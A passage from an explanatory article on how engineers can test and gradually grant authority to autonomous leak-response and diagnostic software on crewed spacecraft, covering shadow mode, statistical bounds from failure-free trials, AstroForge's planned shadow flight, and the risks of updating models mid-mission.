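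Shadow mode comes next in the programme above, although the framework doesn't list it as a separate stage. The software receives live data and records what it would do, but has no connection to the valves. Engineers then compare its decisions with the crew's actions.

Shadow mode is good at finding unnecessary actions. If the software would have closed a valve 12 times in a month without a leak, engineers learn this without disturbing anyone. They learn much less about emergencies, because a month may pass without one. Shadow mode also shares a weakness with recorded data. If the software would have closed a valve that the crew left open, all later readings reflect the crew's decision, so they don't show what would have happened had the valve been closed. Someone still has to work out whether the software or the crew was right when they disagree.

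If the crew can't see the software's decisions, shadow mode also provides no evidence about whether they would rely on them sensibly. Engineers can begin to gather that evidence once the software acts with the crew's consent, but the crew's judgement then makes the software's record look better than it is. Suppose it makes 100 requests, five of them wrong, and the crew refuse four of those five, so the software takes only one wrong action. Engineers who remove the consent step because the error rate was 1 percent will get an error rate of 5 percent. They need to count every wrong request as a failure, including the ones the crew refused. The same applies when a run-time assurance monitor corrects a command.

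In the last stage, a wrong action goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, so a good record from when the assistant needed the crew's consent only partly carries over. Engineers could start with reversible actions and give the crew a long time to object, then shorten that time only as far as the leak requires.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

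(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the leak software fails less than once in 1,000 leaks, engineers need about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total, assuming they don't change the software. If they fix the fault, they have a new system and should start counting again.

A simulator can run 3,000 leaks overnight, but the trials must represent the leaks that crews will face. If 10 percent of real leaks are of an unusual kind, a representative set of 3,000 contains about 300 of them, which supports a bound of only 1 in 100 on the failure rate for that kind. If the simulator leaves that kind out, 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about it.

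Realistic trials are scarce. The exact formula gives these bounds for records without a failure:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 flight | 95% |
| 8 habitat crews | 31% |
| 20 flights, about as many as Dragon's cargo missions before it carried a crew | 14% |
| 300 trials | 1% |
| 3,000 trials | 0.1% |

Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews for the HERA trials of Daphne-AT. Testing 3,000 crews one after another in a single habitat, at 45 days each, would take about 370 years.

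Researchers could get more data by giving each crew a dozen faults. Eight crews would then provide 96 trials, which would give a bound of about 3 percent if the trials were independent. They aren't, because a crew that misunderstands the display during the first fault will probably misunderstand it during the next. Researchers can learn a lot about the assistant by giving each crew many faults, but they need many crews to learn how much crews differ.

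Unwanted actions can happen at any time, so engineers have to count hours to estimate how often they occur. A clean 45-day shadow run lasts 1,080 hours, which gives an upper bound of about one unwanted action every 360 hours, or about 73 over a three-year voyage to Mars and back. The true number may be zero, but the shadow run is too short to rule out 73. A crew could tolerate a ventilation valve closing needlessly every two weeks, but not a hatch closing needlessly that often.

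### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Testing can't practically demonstrate the reliability that engineers want from airliners, where the usual target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic argument for this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the 3/n rule, showing such a rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

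Even decades of airline service fall well short of the evidence needed. The A330 and A340 had flown over 28 million hours when the ATSB investigated Qantas 72. If they had flown all those hours without a failure, that record would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per nine million hours.

Combining several less reliable parts could reduce the testing needed. Suppose the leak software gives a dangerous command in 1 of 100 leaks, and a separate monitor misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through in 1 of 100,000 leaks. Engineers could then test the parts separately with a few thousand trials, instead of the 300,000 they would need to test the whole system.

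Butler and Finelli objected that independence is itself an assumption. Programmers working separately can make mistakes that show up on the same inputs, and measuring how often this happens takes about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. In the leak example, one faulty pressure sensor could mislead both the software and the monitor, even if engineers have verified the monitor.

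Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose we know nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing. Under a simple assumption of prior ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

An assistant that has run for a given time without a failure therefore has only a 50 percent chance of running that long again without one. After 1,080 hours without a failure, its chance of completing a three-year voyage without one is about 4 percent.

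This doesn't mean the assistant will probably fail. Engineers usually know more about a system than how long it has run, such as how simple the code is, how similar systems have performed and what they have proved about it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that most of the confidence in a very low failure rate has to come from this other knowledge, which is hard to quantify. Such knowledge is scarce for a large neural network, because nobody can read the network's rules and check them one by one.

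The safety target for a spacecraft may be much less strict than for an airliner. But even NASA's limit of a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations would take about 120 missions without such a loss to demonstrate from flight experience alone.

### AstroForge's shadow flight

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to run its Solo system in shadow mode before giving it full control. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) quotes the company's statement of 22 September 2026, which sets out two flights. Solo would first run in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, an uncrewed asteroid probe. It would then control a second uncrewed craft, Autonomy-1, which is to "complete its entire mission after separation without a single command from the ground".

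The order of the flights is now in doubt. AstroForge's mission page scheduled DeepSpace-2 for the fourth quarter of 2026, on the same launch as the lunar lander IM-3. By November, Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) listed IM-3 for early 2027, and Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* gave March or April. Autonomy-1 is due to launch in 2027 on Stoke Space's Nova, a rocket that has not yet flown. In October, Nova's upper stage still had to pass cold-propellant and engine tests, according to The Vanguard USA's *Stoke Space moves Nova upper stage to Moses Lake for testing*, and Stoke planned the first flight for the first part of 2027.

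Autonomy-1 could therefore launch soon after DeepSpace-2, or even before it. AstroForge doesn't appear to have announced whether it would delay Autonomy-1 until engineers had studied the shadow results. Even if DeepSpace-2 launches first, it has to travel millions of kilometres to its asteroid, so when Autonomy-1 launches, Solo could have a record for only the first weeks of a mission and not for the arrival.

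If both flights succeed, they will be useful evidence that software can run a spacecraft for a long time without help from Earth, as it would have to on a crewed Mars mission. They won't test whether a crew can understand Solo's decisions, notice a wrong one or take over from it, or whether Solo can run life support. Still, an uncrewed craft is the right place to start, because a failure wouldn't kill anyone on board.

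Another cheap way to get flight experience is to test software on a spacecraft that has finished its main mission. Advanced Space (2024) did this with its CAPSTONE satellite after its main mission near the Moon, testing machine-learning software that included a program for planning manoeuvres without a person in the loop. Operators of crewed ships could do something similar with a cargo vehicle that has already delivered its cargo.

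### When the model changes

All of these calculations assume that the system tested is the one that flies. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and retest those. Retraining a neural network can alter many of its weights, and each weight may affect how it diagnoses many faults. An update that improves its diagnosis of pump failures could therefore make it worse at diagnosing leaks, and results from before the update can't show whether it has.

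When a new version replaces an old one, how much evidence engineers lose depends on how they collected it. They can rerun the simulations overnight and replay the recorded shadow data through the new version, though only in open loop, but they can't replay months of crews working with the old version. Hobbs and colleagues expect designers to begin with models trained only on the ground, then send periodic updates, and perhaps one day let models learn in space. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established concrete steps for verifying systems under these arrangements.

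The crew's trust can also become outdated. Suppose an assistant gets 170 of 200 diagnoses right, and an experienced crew know its weak spots well enough to catch 24 of its 30 errors. Six get through. An update then corrects 20 of the errors but introduces ten new ones in cases where the assistant used to be reliable, so it now gets 180 right. The crew catch eight of the ten remaining old errors but miss all ten new ones, because they have learned not to check those cases. Twelve errors now get through, twice as many as before, even though the assistant is now more accurate.

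Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that updating an AI to be more accurate could make the person and the AI perform worse together.

An update can also give software more authority. Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) describe ASTRA, NASA software on a commercial satellite. Version 2.0 is intended to manage the satellite's power and switch off non-essential equipment when power is short. The designers of such a version need evidence that the new code works and that the software can be trusted with the added authority.

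For a crewed ship, the cautious policy is to freeze the model during the voyage unless it has a dangerous fault. If an update is necessary, the new version could run in shadow mode beside the old one. Engineers would review the cases where the two disagree, show the crew examples, and require consent in those cases until the new version has its own track record.

### Waiting for proof or learning in flight

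People who want to grant authority sooner can argue that withholding it also kills people. Suppose crews in a simulator mishandle 1 in 20 fast leaks on their own, and the software has handled 300 representative leaks without a failure. Its failure rate is then probably below 1 in 100. Requiring 3,000 trials without a failure would leave the next crew relying on a method that is probably at least five times as likely to fail. The standard should be whether the software performs better than the crew would without it.

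Opponents can reply that the comparison covers only the leaks in the test, and leaves out closures when there is no leak, faults that nobody simulated, and the possibility that crews will practise less once the software does the job. If the first real evidence on these comes in flight, the crew are test subjects. Test pilots accept this too, but they can usually end the test and land. A crew halfway to Mars can't go home, though they can switch the software off if they realise in time that something is wrong.

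How much evidence to require should depend mainly on what a wrong action would do. For a ventilation valve that the crew can reopen, 300 representative trials, a clean shadow run and a period of acting only with crew consent seem enough to let the software close it without asking during a fast leak. The same record would be far too weak for closing a hatch or cancelling an engine burn. Where a false activation could kill the crew, no feasible number of trials will be enough by itself, so designers need a physical or verified limit on what the software can do, or should leave the decision to the crew if there is time.
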